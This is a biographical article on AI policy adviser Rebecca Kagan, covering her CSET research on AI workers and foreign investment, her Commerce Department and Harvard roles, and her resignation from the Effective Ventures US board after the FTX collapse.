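# Rebecca Kagan: career in AI policy and effective altruism

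## Who is Rebecca Kagan, and what does the public record show of her career?

Rebecca Kagan is an American adviser on AI policy. In January 2026 she was both a senior policy adviser at the US Department of Commerce and a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Some years earlier she worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, where she co-wrote three papers on the American AI industry. She is also known for resigning in April 2023 as a trustee of Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several projects of the effective altruism movement. In *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board*, three of the charity's leaders, Robinson, Ross and Beckstead (2023), attributed her resignation to disagreement with the boards' "strategy and approach" over the preceding months. Those months followed the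 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to the movement.

Almost everything known about her jobs comes from short biographies posted by CSET and Harvard, and from the notice of a single talk. Institutions usually print such biographies largely as the person supplies them. The biographies are good evidence of her degrees and job titles, but poor evidence of her daily work.

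Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The name also covers the community and organisations around it. Inside Philanthropy's *How Effective is Effective Altruism?* describes its philosophy as doing as much good as you can with the resources you have. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA and AI safety work, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz co-founded it, and they have given away more than $5 billion through their own foundation, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

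CSET studies what new technologies mean for security and briefs officials on its findings. It opened in 2019 with seed money from Open Philanthropy, which its annual report lists as the only donor above $100 million, with the next band running from $1 million to $6 million (CSET, 2023). The centre where Kagan began in AI policy therefore got most of its money from a funder close to EA. But CSET describes its research as independent of funders' views, and a job there does not show that someone belonged to the movement. Kagan's seat on the Effective Ventures board is much better evidence that she did.

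### Brown University and CSET

Kagan studied politics, philosophy and economics at Brown University, and CSET lists the degree on its page about her. Her Harvard biography, the Berkman Klein Center's *Rebecca Kagan*, adds that she graduated magna cum laude and "has a background in social innovation", a phrase commonly used for social enterprises and new kinds of charity. The biography doesn't list an employer or project for that background, and neither institution gives a graduation year.

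Her exact dates at CSET are unclear, but she worked there for at most about two years, because the centre opened in 2019 and a CSET paper from February 2021 describes her as a former employee. The centre was still growing at that time, from two people at the start to 63 full-time staff in 2023.

The two institutions describe the job differently. CSET lists her as an External Affairs Specialist. The Berkman Klein Center omits that title and instead mentions a newsletter and research on foreign investment in American AI start-ups and on how the technology sector sees the US Department of Defense (DOD). At a think tank, external affairs usually means dealing with journalists, officials and readers, so a newsletter would naturally fall to that team. CSET had a director of external affairs, Lynne Weil, whose staff biography survives as a copy in LittleSis, a database of institutional ties, on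 the page *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University*. CSET's own page lists the three papers, which confirms that Kagan also did research, but CSET did not give her the title of research fellow or analyst.

Kagan's Harvard biography describes the newsletter, without naming it, as biweekly and about AI's implications for national security. It was almost certainly *policy.ai*, CSET's newsletter on AI, emerging technology and security policy, although no issue with Kagan's byline has been found. CSET's archive page credits the newsletter to Alex Friedland, who was also writing it in 2023, and calls it a monthly. The early issues were more frequent. Six in the archive cover events of autumn 2019, which roughly matches the biweekly schedule in Kagan's biography, and they fall within the period when she could have worked at CSET.

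An unsigned issue from about the beginning of October 2019 shows what the work involved, though Kagan may not have written it. CSET led with an OpenAI experiment in which teams of AI agents played billions of games of hide-and-seek and learned to use tools in ways their programmers had not expected. CSET cautioned that the method would be hard to apply in the real world because it needed so many repetitions. The issue also covered a California bill to keep facial recognition out of police cameras for three years, and a French military AI strategy that committed 430 million euros by 2025. The government section included a Senate bill with an extra $8 million for AI research at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). There was also a reading list, a translated Chinese document on the technologies that interested China's military, and the dates of coming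 conferences. In another issue that October, CSET reported on a House bill to offer permanent residence to foreigners with advanced science degrees, and tied it to the centre's own findings on immigration and AI talent. If Kagan wrote issues like these, she spent her fortnights on appropriations bills, agency reorganisations and foreign defence plans, which is closer to the work of a government policy office than to academic research.

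Neither of Kagan's biographies lists a job at Open Philanthropy, and there is no known public record of one. By contrast, LittleSis's copy of the biography of Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, lists Toner's earlier job at Open Philanthropy.

### Harvard Law School

After CSET, Kagan went to Harvard Law School. The school lists her in its class of 2024, and the Berkman Klein Center says she received her J.D. cum laude. A full-time J.D. takes three years, so she probably started in the autumn of 2021, though no source gives the date. She left the board of Effective Ventures US before graduating, probably while she was a law student.

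### The Department of Commerce

Her post at Commerce is in the Office of Policy and Strategic Planning, a staff office that serves the Secretary of Commerce. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Office of Policy and Strategic Planning* (2008), the order that defines the office's functions, places it under a director who reports to the department's chief of staff. Staff analyse policy questions and prepare briefings for the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. They also pass new assignments to the department's bureaus, settle which bureau leads on each, and work with bureau heads when the department needs a single position. An archived department page from President Trump's first term, also titled *Office of Policy and Strategic Planning*, describes the same work more plainly as setting priorities, advising the department's leaders and coordinating the bureaus.

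Coordination matters a good deal in AI because Commerce's powers over it are split among bureaus. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips. NIST develops technical standards and houses the government's main unit for testing AI models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration advises the President on internet policy and runs the large federal broadband grants. The 2008 order gives all three, along with the patent office and others, seats on a Technology Council meant to deal with technology questions that cut across bureaus. The director of Kagan's office chairs the council under that order. It is unclear whether the council still meets.

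The department faced many such questions in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule that limited exports of AI chips country by country. The next month Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute, the model-testing unit at NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the department to set up a programme for exporting American AI as complete packages, from chips to applications. In December 2025 another order gave the Secretary 90 days to identify state AI laws that the administration considered onerous, as part of a wider effort to keep states from regulating AI. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider case by case some sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. It had previously presumed it would refuse such sales.

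No source connects Kagan with any of these decisions. The Berkman Klein Center says only that she works "on AI policy", and her title gives no more detail. The 2008 order provides for a Senior Policy Advisor for Technology and Privacy, who chairs the Technology Council when the director is away, but neither Harvard nor the department gives Kagan that longer title. Kagan was not the only person with the shorter title. In January 2026, Kat Megas was a senior policy adviser on science and technology in the Secretary's office and also led projects on cybersecurity, privacy and AI at NIST, according to CES's *Kat Megas*, a speaker page for the electronics trade show.

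The public record doesn't show when Kagan joined the department. She presumably took up a senior post only after finishing her degree in 2024, and the earliest dated evidence of her being there is the notice of her talk in January 2026. The Biden administration was in office for the first part of that period and the Trump administration for the rest, so either could have hired her. It is also unclear whether she came as a political appointee, as a civil servant or on a temporary arrangement, so her job doesn't indicate her politics or her opinion of either administration's approach to AI.

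### The Harvard fellowship and the talk of January 2026

The Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and increasingly AI, calls Kagan an "AI Fellow" in the text of her biography and a "Non-Employee Project Fellow" above it. Besides holding a yearly open call, the centre appoints fellows to particular projects at any time of year. Some of these project fellows are paid employees, but Kagan's title indicates that she is not an employee. The centre does not name her project.

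It is less clear how the fellowship relates to the Commerce job. The biography mentions both in one sentence, as though a Harvard fellow had gone to work at the department. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act does let federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, used it to bring his former colleague Ben Buchanan into the Biden White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. But no source describes Kagan's post as such a loan, and the word "non-employee" counts against it, since institutions lend out people they employ. She more likely held an unpaid affiliation with Harvard alongside a government job, though this is an inference from the "non-employee" label.

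On 28 January 2026 she gave a lunchtime talk at the centre, a day after Buchanan had appeared there to discuss national security and AI. Harvard Law School's announcement, *Under the Hood of AI Policymaking*, mentioned new executive orders, changing export controls and the contest between federal and state regulation, along with the questions of how officials reach such decisions, who is in the room and how agencies coordinate. Kagan was to explain who the key players were and what the work is like from inside government. The school recommended the event to students considering public service or technology policy. The talk was full, in person only and off the record. The Berkman Klein Center's *Under the Hood of AI Policymaking* repeats the description and has no summary of what she said, so the notices don't show her opinions on the subject. The three policy topics all touch her department,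 but they come from the organisers' description of Washington at the time and are not a list of her assignments.

The people she was to describe soon changed. By June, David Sacks had left his White House role in AI policy for a presidential advisory council, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagreed about how far the Treasury should be involved in the administration's response to AI. The division of labour between Washington and the states was also unsettled in the autumn. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Republican senators blocking attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills while states pressed ahead, with Florida seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models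 without independent safety guardrails.

It is uncertain whether Kagan still holds either position in late 2026. Her Harvard biography uses the present tense but is undated, and the latest event on it is the January talk. The Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Announces New Fellows for Spring 2026* (2026) does not list her among the newcomers, and the centre's *BKC Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows* (2026) does not name her. Neither omission is strong evidence that she left, because she was already a fellow in January, before the spring group arrived, and the centre welcomes back returning fellows in the later announcement without naming them.

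## What did the AI policy research she co-wrote find?

Kagan co-wrote four publications about AI, all published in 2020 or early 2021. Three are short CSET papers. One is a survey of how AI professionals felt about working for the DOD, and the other two are briefs on who was investing in American AI start-ups. The fourth publication is a long report, with 59 authors, on how AI developers could back up their claims about their systems. All four predate ChatGPT and describe a much smaller AI industry than today's.

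### AI professionals and the Defense Department

A protest at Google led to the survey. In 2017 the DOD started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google took an 18-month contract to work on it. The next year thousands of Google employees told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a signed letter that "Google should not be in the business of war." Several resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Microsoft employees similarly objected to their company's bid for JEDI, a large DOD cloud-computing contract, but Microsoft went ahead with the bid and won the contract in October 2019.

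Press coverage treated the protests as a sign of a rift between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. The little research on the subject was mixed. One think-tank study found that the relationship was strained, but in a survey that BuzzFeed News published in 2019, 59 percent of technology workers agreed that their industry should work with the government on military projects. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, asked people with AI skills about working on military projects. The title quotes two respondents, one on the best reason to take DOD work and the other on the best reason to refuse it.

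The three researchers searched LinkedIn for people who listed skills such as machine learning or computer vision and who worked at companies with many such employees in six metropolitan areas, including San Francisco, New York and Washington. They emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020 and got 160 replies, a response rate of 4 percent. Many respondents skipped some questions, so most of the results are based on fewer than 160 people.

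Of the 140 people who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on an AI project with DOD funding, nearly 40 percent were neutral and under a quarter were negative. East Coast and West Coast employees did not differ significantly, which is evidence against a specifically Californian hostility to the DOD. People who had already worked on DOD projects were more positive than those who had not. The experience may have improved their opinion, but people who dislike the DOD also tend to avoid such jobs.

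Asked for reasons in their own words, about 65 percent of respondents named some form of doing good as the best reason to take the work, and 59 percent named doing harm as the best reason to refuse it. From a fixed list, respondents most often chose interesting problems as the benefit and discomfort with how the DOD would use the technology as the drawback. The DOD had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, but 67 percent of respondents were not at all familiar with them, and over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness to take the work.

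The most informative part of the survey was an experiment in which each respondent read about one of five imaginary DOD contracts that their employer might bid for and said how willing they would be to work on it. Two contracts were for predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief, either in the United States or worldwide with allies. Two were for augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective, also in an American and an allied version. The fifth was for the department's back-office administration. The share willing to work on the contract was 86 percent for American disaster relief, 81 percent for global disaster relief, and 42 percent for the American battlefield project. Across all five groups it was 64 percent, which implies that a little over half of the people in the back-office and allied battlefield groups combined were willing.

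These groups were small. Only 19 people read about the American battlefield contract, so 42 percent means 8 people. A Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion from a small sample, shows how little 8 people can establish. For a sample proportion p from n people it runs from the lower to the upper value of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 8/19 and n = 19, the midpoint is 0.434 and the margin is 0.203 on either side, so the interval runs from roughly 23 to 64 percent. The true figure among similar people could therefore be a small minority or a clear majority. The same calculation for American disaster relief, where 18 of 21 people were willing, gives about 65 to 95 percent. The two ranges just miss each other, and Aiken and her co-authors found a statistically significant difference when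 they compared the relief and battlefield projects. It is fairly safe to say that these respondents preferred relief work, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The experiment also didn't test attitudes to weapons, since it concerned a headset for soldiers rather than a machine that selects its own targets. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed machine learning researchers and found that 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while 6 percent strongly opposed them working on military logistics. Among those who opposed the weapons work, 75 percent said they would avoid it themselves, and 42 percent of those respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign. In the CSET survey, resignation was among the least popular responses to any of the five contracts.

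The Wilson interval accounts only for chance. A larger problem is that 96 percent of the people invited did not answer. The respondents matched the intended sample in employer size and city, but they may have differed in their opinions of the military, which the 160 replies can't show. The researchers got about the same response rate when they tried an invitation that didn't mention defence or security, which is some evidence that the topic itself wasn't putting people off. They still warned that non-response could "skew our results in unpredictable ways" and called the survey a first step. Later writers have relied on it more heavily. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) treats it as the only contemporary study of how far ethics affects AI firms' willingness to work with the DOD. But Aiken and colleagues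 surveyed employees, while executives decide which contracts a firm bids for.

Since then the companies have moved much closer to the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Google had dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons that February. In 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that about a thousand employees signed a letter against the deal. Google kept the deal. Anthropic refused similar terms, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

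Some employees still resign over military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind in October 2026 because of its military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). But current and former Google staff told Nolan that employees have less leverage than in 2018. One former employee blamed layoffs and Google's closure of many internal mailing lists. People entering the field may also care less about ethics than the Maven protests suggested. For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues when looking for a job.

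### Chinese investors in American AI start-ups

The two investor briefs address the worry that investors in young AI companies might gain influence over technology important to national security. The US government's main tool for preventing this is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign investments. In 2018 Congress extended the committee's powers from takeovers to some minority stakes, but the government had used the process to block only five investments in the 30 years to 2020. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, wanted all Chinese and Russian investors in AI companies to notify the committee.

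In *From China to San Francisco*, Kagan, Gelles and Arnold (2021) tried to measure Chinese investment in leading American AI start-ups. They took 177 start-ups from lists by Forbes and the data firm CB Insights, and looked up their investors in Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and funding deals. They did the same for 151 leading start-ups in other industries for comparison. China, including Hong Kong, was the most common foreign location of investors in the AI group. It accounted for 5 percent of them, but 20 percent of the AI start-ups had at least one Chinese investor.

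The two percentages are compatible because one counts investors and the other counts companies. Suppose ten start-ups have ten different investors each, and five of the 100 investors are Chinese. If those five are spread across two of the start-ups, Chinese investors make up 5 percent of investors but have backed 20 percent of companies. In the real data, about 35 companies had a Chinese investor. About two dozen of those had only one, but at Pony.ai, a self-driving car company that launched in China and California at the same time, 13 of the 22 investors were Chinese.

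The authors concluded that Chinese investors were disproportionately interested in AI, because 20 percent of the leading AI start-ups had a Chinese investor, compared with only 13 percent of the leading non-AI start-ups. The evidence for this is mixed. In one footnote the authors call the difference statistically significant, but in another they say that companies had a Chinese investor because they were leading start-ups, not because they worked on AI. A simple test on the approximate counts, 35 of 177 companies against 20 of 151, gives a p-value of about 0.11, which would not normally count as significant. The comparison by number of investors is stronger, at 5 percent against 2 percent, although a few companies with Chinese roots, like Pony.ai, account for much of the difference.

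The 177 start-ups in the brief had raised $21 billion, including $3 billion in funding rounds with at least one Chinese investor. Several investors usually take part in a round, and the authors counted the whole round if any of them was Chinese. If a Chinese fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, all $100 million went into the total. The $3 billion is therefore an upper limit on the Chinese money in those rounds, and the true amount was probably far lower. Leading start-ups outside AI had also raised about 15 percent of their money in such rounds, so this measure shows no special Chinese interest in AI.

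Kagan and her co-authors left open whether the investors wanted profits, technology or both. CSET's *Tracking AI Investment*, an earlier study that Arnold worked on, found no sign that Chinese investors abroad disproportionately sought out AI companies relevant to defence. CSET had only low to moderate confidence in its broader finding that they chose much the same kinds of AI as other investors. It accepted that some Chinese investors aim to obtain sensitive technology, but thought they were a small part of the market.

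Crunchbase has gaps that affect all of these numbers. It listed 1,191 investors in the AI start-ups but gave a location for only 919, so the 5 percent describes about three-quarters of them. Investors were also classified by location rather than ownership, so a California fund with Chinese money behind it would count as American. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), which uses newer CSET figures, notes that companies typically do not disclose the amount in around 40 percent of deals and that CSET estimates the missing amounts. The 2021 brief does not mention any such estimates, so its dollar totals may be too low.

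In February 2025, President Trump ordered the government to use CFIUS and other legal powers to restrict China-linked investment in American technology. The order went further than the case-by-case reviews of 2021.

### Corporate investors

The companion brief from CSET used similar data to cover investment by established companies. Corporate investors were 16 percent of the investors in leading AI start-ups, but 71 percent of the start-ups had at least one, for the same reason that a few Chinese investors could reach many companies. Leading AI start-ups also had more corporate investors than leading start-ups in other industries. GV, formerly Google Ventures, was the most active strategic investor, followed by Intel. Strategic investors are companies that invest partly to further their own business. Wells Fargo was the most active financial company.

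Corporate money has become far more important since then. By mid-2025, corporate investors made up nearly 75 percent of AI venture investment by value, though they were making fewer deals, according to PitchBook's *Meta's $10B bet on Scale AI highlights a trend*. Aranca's *Quarterly Spotlight Corporate Venture Capital Deal Analysis* (2026) puts corporate venture investment across all industries at about $220 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with very large AI rounds driving the increase. Such totals often include the full value of any round that a corporate investor joined, so they should be treated with the same caution as the $3 billion in the China brief.

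### Trustworthy AI development

Kagan is also listed 45th of 59 authors on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an April 2020 report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. Four of the authors, including her, worked at CSET, and others came from OpenAI, Google and several universities. The first five share credit as lead authors, and the rest appear roughly in order of contribution. According to a note on the first page, some only reviewed a section or joined discussions, and those other than the lead authors, including Kagan, don't necessarily endorse everything in the report. It doesn't identify which parts, if any, she wrote.

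The paper starts from the problem that many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to check whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues compared this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft mainly because of the laws, inspections and engineering standards behind it rather than the manufacturer's publicity. They wanted AI developers to make "verifiable claims", statements that could turn out to be false and that people can test against evidence. "We care about privacy" is too vague to test, but an outsider who could inspect a system could test the claim that it keeps no copy of users' messages. They saw verification as only part of the answer, since some important claims can't be checked and governments would still have to give developers reasons to behave well.

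The authors made ten recommendations, divided into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. One institutional mechanism is third-party auditing, in which an independent auditor gets confidential access to a company's systems and checks its claims, so the company doesn't have to publish its secrets. A software example is the audit trail, a log of how developers built and tested a system and what it did in use, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. For hardware, they proposed that a laboratory measure precisely how much computing power a project used. If an auditor then found that the company had much more computing power than its declared projects needed, that could be a sign of unreported work.

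They asked only for a task force to study options for auditing AI systems, because no established methods existed and it was unclear who would pay. By late 2026 several laboratories had gone further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other assessors that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. According to Reuters, the White House said in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

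These arrangements are voluntary, and legal requirements have developed more slowly. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits do not begin until 2028.

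## Why did she resign from the board of Effective Ventures US?

Kagan resigned because she disagreed with how the boards of Effective Ventures (EV) and other EA leaders acted before and after FTX collapsed. She gave that explanation in April 2024, about a year after she left. She did not name the decisions she opposed, so the circumstances suggest several possible causes but don't show which mattered most.

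### The charity and its trustees

EV began in 2011 as a legal home for two small projects: 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. It became a fiscal sponsor, a charity that runs projects under its own legal status so that they don't have to set up their own charities. By November 2022 it housed 11 projects and three independent researchers, according to *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) by Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023. Besides the original two, EV housed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the grant-maker EA Funds, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford.

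EV was two charities, EV UK and EV US, each with its own board. Having a charity in each country let projects hire staff and offer donors tax relief in both. The arrangement confused outsiders, partly because both charities had until recently used the name Centre for Effective Altruism, which was also the name of one of their projects. The projects were legally parts of EV, as the boards explained in Effective Ventures' *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*, though many people thought they were separate non-profits. EV's trustees were responsible for all of the projects.

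The trustees were responsible for the charity's legal compliance, strategy and finances. A chief executive normally handles daily management at a large charity, but EV had none before November 2022, and its project heads reported directly to the boards. EV US's revenue also grew from $21.7 million in 2020 to $75.8 million in the year to June 2022, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa*. Robinson thought EV's trustees spent more time on the job than most charity trustees do, but still too little on each project.

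EV US's filings do not list Kagan for the first half of 2021 but do list her for the year from July 2021 to June 2022, so she joined during those twelve months. Effective Ventures' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), which covers that year, lists Kagan, Nick Beckstead and Nicole Ross as the three voting trustees. Beckstead was the only member of the earlier four-person board who stayed on.

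EV US counted only one of the three trustees as independent. This was probably Beckstead, since the tax authorities' test for independence concerns pay and business dealings, and he was the only one with no pay listed. But he also ran FTX's charitable foundation, and the test could reveal little about that conflict of interest, which later mattered most.

Kagan's listed pay for the calendar year 2021 was $34,549, all from a related organisation, presumably EV UK, rather than EV US. She had left CSET by February 2021, so the money may have been for a job between CSET and law school, though the return gives her title only as trustee. EV US listed no pay for her in the following year.

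### Two people to decide about FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. EV had received almost $27 million from the company and its foundation that year, and the FTX estate, which collects the company's assets to repay its creditors, might sue to recover it. Because the projects were not separate legal entities, a claim over money given to one could fall on all of them. Some projects had also spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. EV's staff needed some time to work out how much FTX money the two charities still had.

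Sam Bankman-Fried had been a trustee of EV US. Filings on ProPublica list him as treasurer from 2013 to 2015 and as a board member until 2018, and the filing for 2019 lists him as a former member, so he had left well before Kagan joined. The more immediate problem was that two serving trustees had ties to his philanthropy. Beckstead, who sat on both boards, was chief executive of the FTX Foundation. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the EA movement and a trustee of EV UK, was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's grant-making programme, the Future Fund.

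Both men recused themselves from FTX matters in early November. That left three trustees to decide those matters at EV UK but only two, Kagan and Ross, at EV US. Ross was also an employee of CEA, one of the projects the EV US board oversaw. If he and Kagan disagreed on an FTX question, the board could not act unless one persuaded the other or gave way.

The US board's authority was also unclear at first. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report* (2023), EV UK was the sole member of EV US until December 2022. A sole member of an American non-profit can usually appoint and remove its trustees, so the British board probably had formal power over Kagan's for the first weeks of the crisis. The two charities then drew up a written agreement about their independence, but they continued to coordinate their legal, financial and communications strategies, so many of Kagan's decisions also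 depended on people in Britain.

The trustees had a heavy workload. The boards did much of the daily management themselves until they appointed interim chief executives, Howie Lempel for EV UK in November and Robinson for EV US in January. Even after that, according to Robinson, they held hour-long meetings twice a week for many months, with other duties in between. Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel, two EV UK trustees, also wanted to leave in early 2023 but stayed another year to help EV through the crisis, according to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*. The workload alone could have led a trustee to resign, but neither Kagan nor EV gave it as her reason.

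### The announcement of her resignation

EV US announced the resignation on 17 April 2023, although according to its tax filing, her term ended in March. One reader had noticed the change on EV's website 18 days before the announcement and complained that the charity was slow to tell people who was in charge. Robinson and colleagues thanked Kagan for her dedication and insights, particularly in the months since the crisis began. They said she planned to give a public account, which they would welcome.

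In the same notice they named Robinson himself and Eli Rose as new trustees. Rose worked on EA community-building at Open Philanthropy, EV's largest donor, where Robinson had been chief of staff before he joined EV US. They joined Beckstead and Ross, both former Open Philanthropy employees, so every member of the new board was a current or former employee of the donor.

One reader called this a "conflict of interest nightmare" and asked whether the trustees had discussed it. The reader thought EV, as a central hub, should balance the interests of the whole movement, and doubted that people so close to one funder could do so. Another pointed out that Robinson and Ross were both on EV's staff and would have to sit out some votes. Beckstead was still recused on FTX, so very few trustees might again be able to vote on an important question.

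A third reader defended the appointments, arguing that the board had been too small for a major crisis and had probably known that Kagan might leave, so it made sense to add two people quickly and search more widely later. This was an outsider's guess, but EV did search more widely soon afterwards. *Apply or nominate someone to join the boards of Effective Ventures* invited applications and nominations for both boards, with a deadline of 4 June. The defence is a reasonable explanation for the speed of the appointments, but it doesn't explain why both had to come from the same funder.

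### What she said in April 2024

Kagan did not publish the promised account in 2023. When she did write about her resignation, in a short statement in early April 2024, she said she had dropped the plan partly because writing the account would have been "very costly" to her and partly because she had believed it would make no difference. She did not say whether she meant legal, professional or personal consequences.

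Kagan attributed her resignation to "significant disagreements with the board of EV and EA leadership", especially over their actions before and after the FTX crisis. EV US had announced a narrower reason. Robinson and his colleagues had mentioned only the boards' strategy over the previous few months, which would exclude events before FTX collapsed, and had not mentioned leaders outside EV. Kagan was a trustee for at least the last four months before the collapse, so she shared responsibility for EV US during part of the period she criticized.

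Her most specific criticism in the statement was that some EA leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person and tied the movement to FTX, and had then shown no interest in reforms or investigations once the fraud came out. She gave these as examples of mistakes in the movement, not as her reasons for resigning, though they are probably close to them. She also called for an outside investigation and more clarity about who leads EA.

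She supported the boards' decisions to repay the FTX estate, turn the projects into separate organisations and, in effect, disband EV. EV announced all of these about nine months after she left. She may have wanted them sooner, but by 2024 they were not what she and her former colleagues disagreed about.

Kagan did not say which decisions she had opposed, which colleagues she had disagreed with or what evidence she had seen that warnings were ignored, so outsiders could not judge the dispute. Several readers asked for these details. One argued that alleging serious mistakes without names or particulars might shield people who had behaved badly and make ordinary misjudgements look worse than they were. Kagan offered to discuss her reasons privately with people who asked.

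Kagan's statement isn't evidence against any particular person, and readers can't work out by elimination whom she meant. Beckstead was recused, so Ross was the only other American trustee deciding on FTX. But Kagan also blamed EA's leadership in general, and the British trustees and the two chief executives helped to shape the policies of both charities. Beckstead's recusal does not rule him out either, because her complaint included events before November 2022.

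Two disputed policies from her last months on the board are plausible causes. One restricted public comment about FTX. In November and December 2022, staff and trustees needed central approval for anything they said publicly about it, because EV's lawyers had warned that public statements carried legal risk. EV relaxed the rule considerably in February 2023. According to Robinson, Kagan had intended to say more in public about this policy but resigned before she did. It is unclear whether she meant to defend or criticise it. Robinson later judged that the policy had seriously damaged the movement's understanding of events, but he was unsure whether adopting it had been a mistake.

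The other was the position of the recused trustees. EV US was waiting for the results of an investigation by the law firm Mintz before deciding whether anyone should leave the board over FTX. Beckstead remained its chair until August 2023, nine months after FTX collapsed. Someone who thought leaders had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried might well have objected to the wait, but there is no record of Kagan's opinion on it.

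Robinson's retrospective supports Kagan's general explanation. By October 2024, every trustee who had served on either board when FTX collapsed had left. Robinson listed disagreements with "the board of EV and EA leadership" among the causes, almost the same words Kagan had used. He probably took the phrase from her statement, so it shows he accepted her account but is not independent evidence for it.

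The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, judged EV UK more favourably than Kagan did. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's money after FTX collapsed. It also found weaknesses from before the collapse. EV UK had not required new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, and the two trustees with FTX roles had at times left it unclear which organisation they were acting for. But the Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money. These findings don't refute Kagan, because the Commission examined whether the British trustees had met their legal duties, while she had served on the American board and was criticising the judgement of a wider group of leaders.

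### The settlement and the end of EV

EV announced its settlement with the FTX estate on 13 December 2023. EV UK and EV US paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, as Robinson (2023) reported in *EV updates*. EV UK's part was $4,246,503, according to the Charity Commission, which leaves about $22.5 million for EV US, or 40 percent of its net assets in June 2022. The money came either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to its use for the settlement, so EV's projects could tell new donors that their gifts would not go to the estate.

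A reader who looked at the court papers added that the settlement covered only the money from 2022, about 90 percent of what FTX had given. EV kept the rest, which dated from 2018 and 2019. Another reader thought the older gifts were too small to be worth a lawsuit.

In the same announcement, Robinson said that all of EV's projects would become independent, probably within one to two years. Most wanted to leave. The crisis had shown that a lawsuit over one project's donor could threaten ten others, and the projects also disagreed about how much legal risk to take. For example, CEA depended on public discussion of EA, while some other projects gained nothing from talking about FTX but still bore legal risk when EV's staff talked about it. Robinson also expected projects to get closer supervision from their own boards.

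CEA announced its departure the next month. Several projects had completed the move by October 2024, but EV US still took in $42.4 million in the year to June 2024, so much of the work had remained there until then. Robinson expected the two charities to wind down gradually once the projects had left. Effective Ventures describes Rose, by then a trustee of EV UK, as an employee of Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025, so EV UK still had a board after that date.

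## Did effective altruism need the outside investigation she called for?

Kagan had a good case for an outside investigation, even though EA's leaders probably couldn't have caught the fraud at FTX. Journalists have reported that several leaders heard serious complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty years before the collapse. Accounts of what they heard conflict, and no independent investigator has published an attempt to establish which are right.

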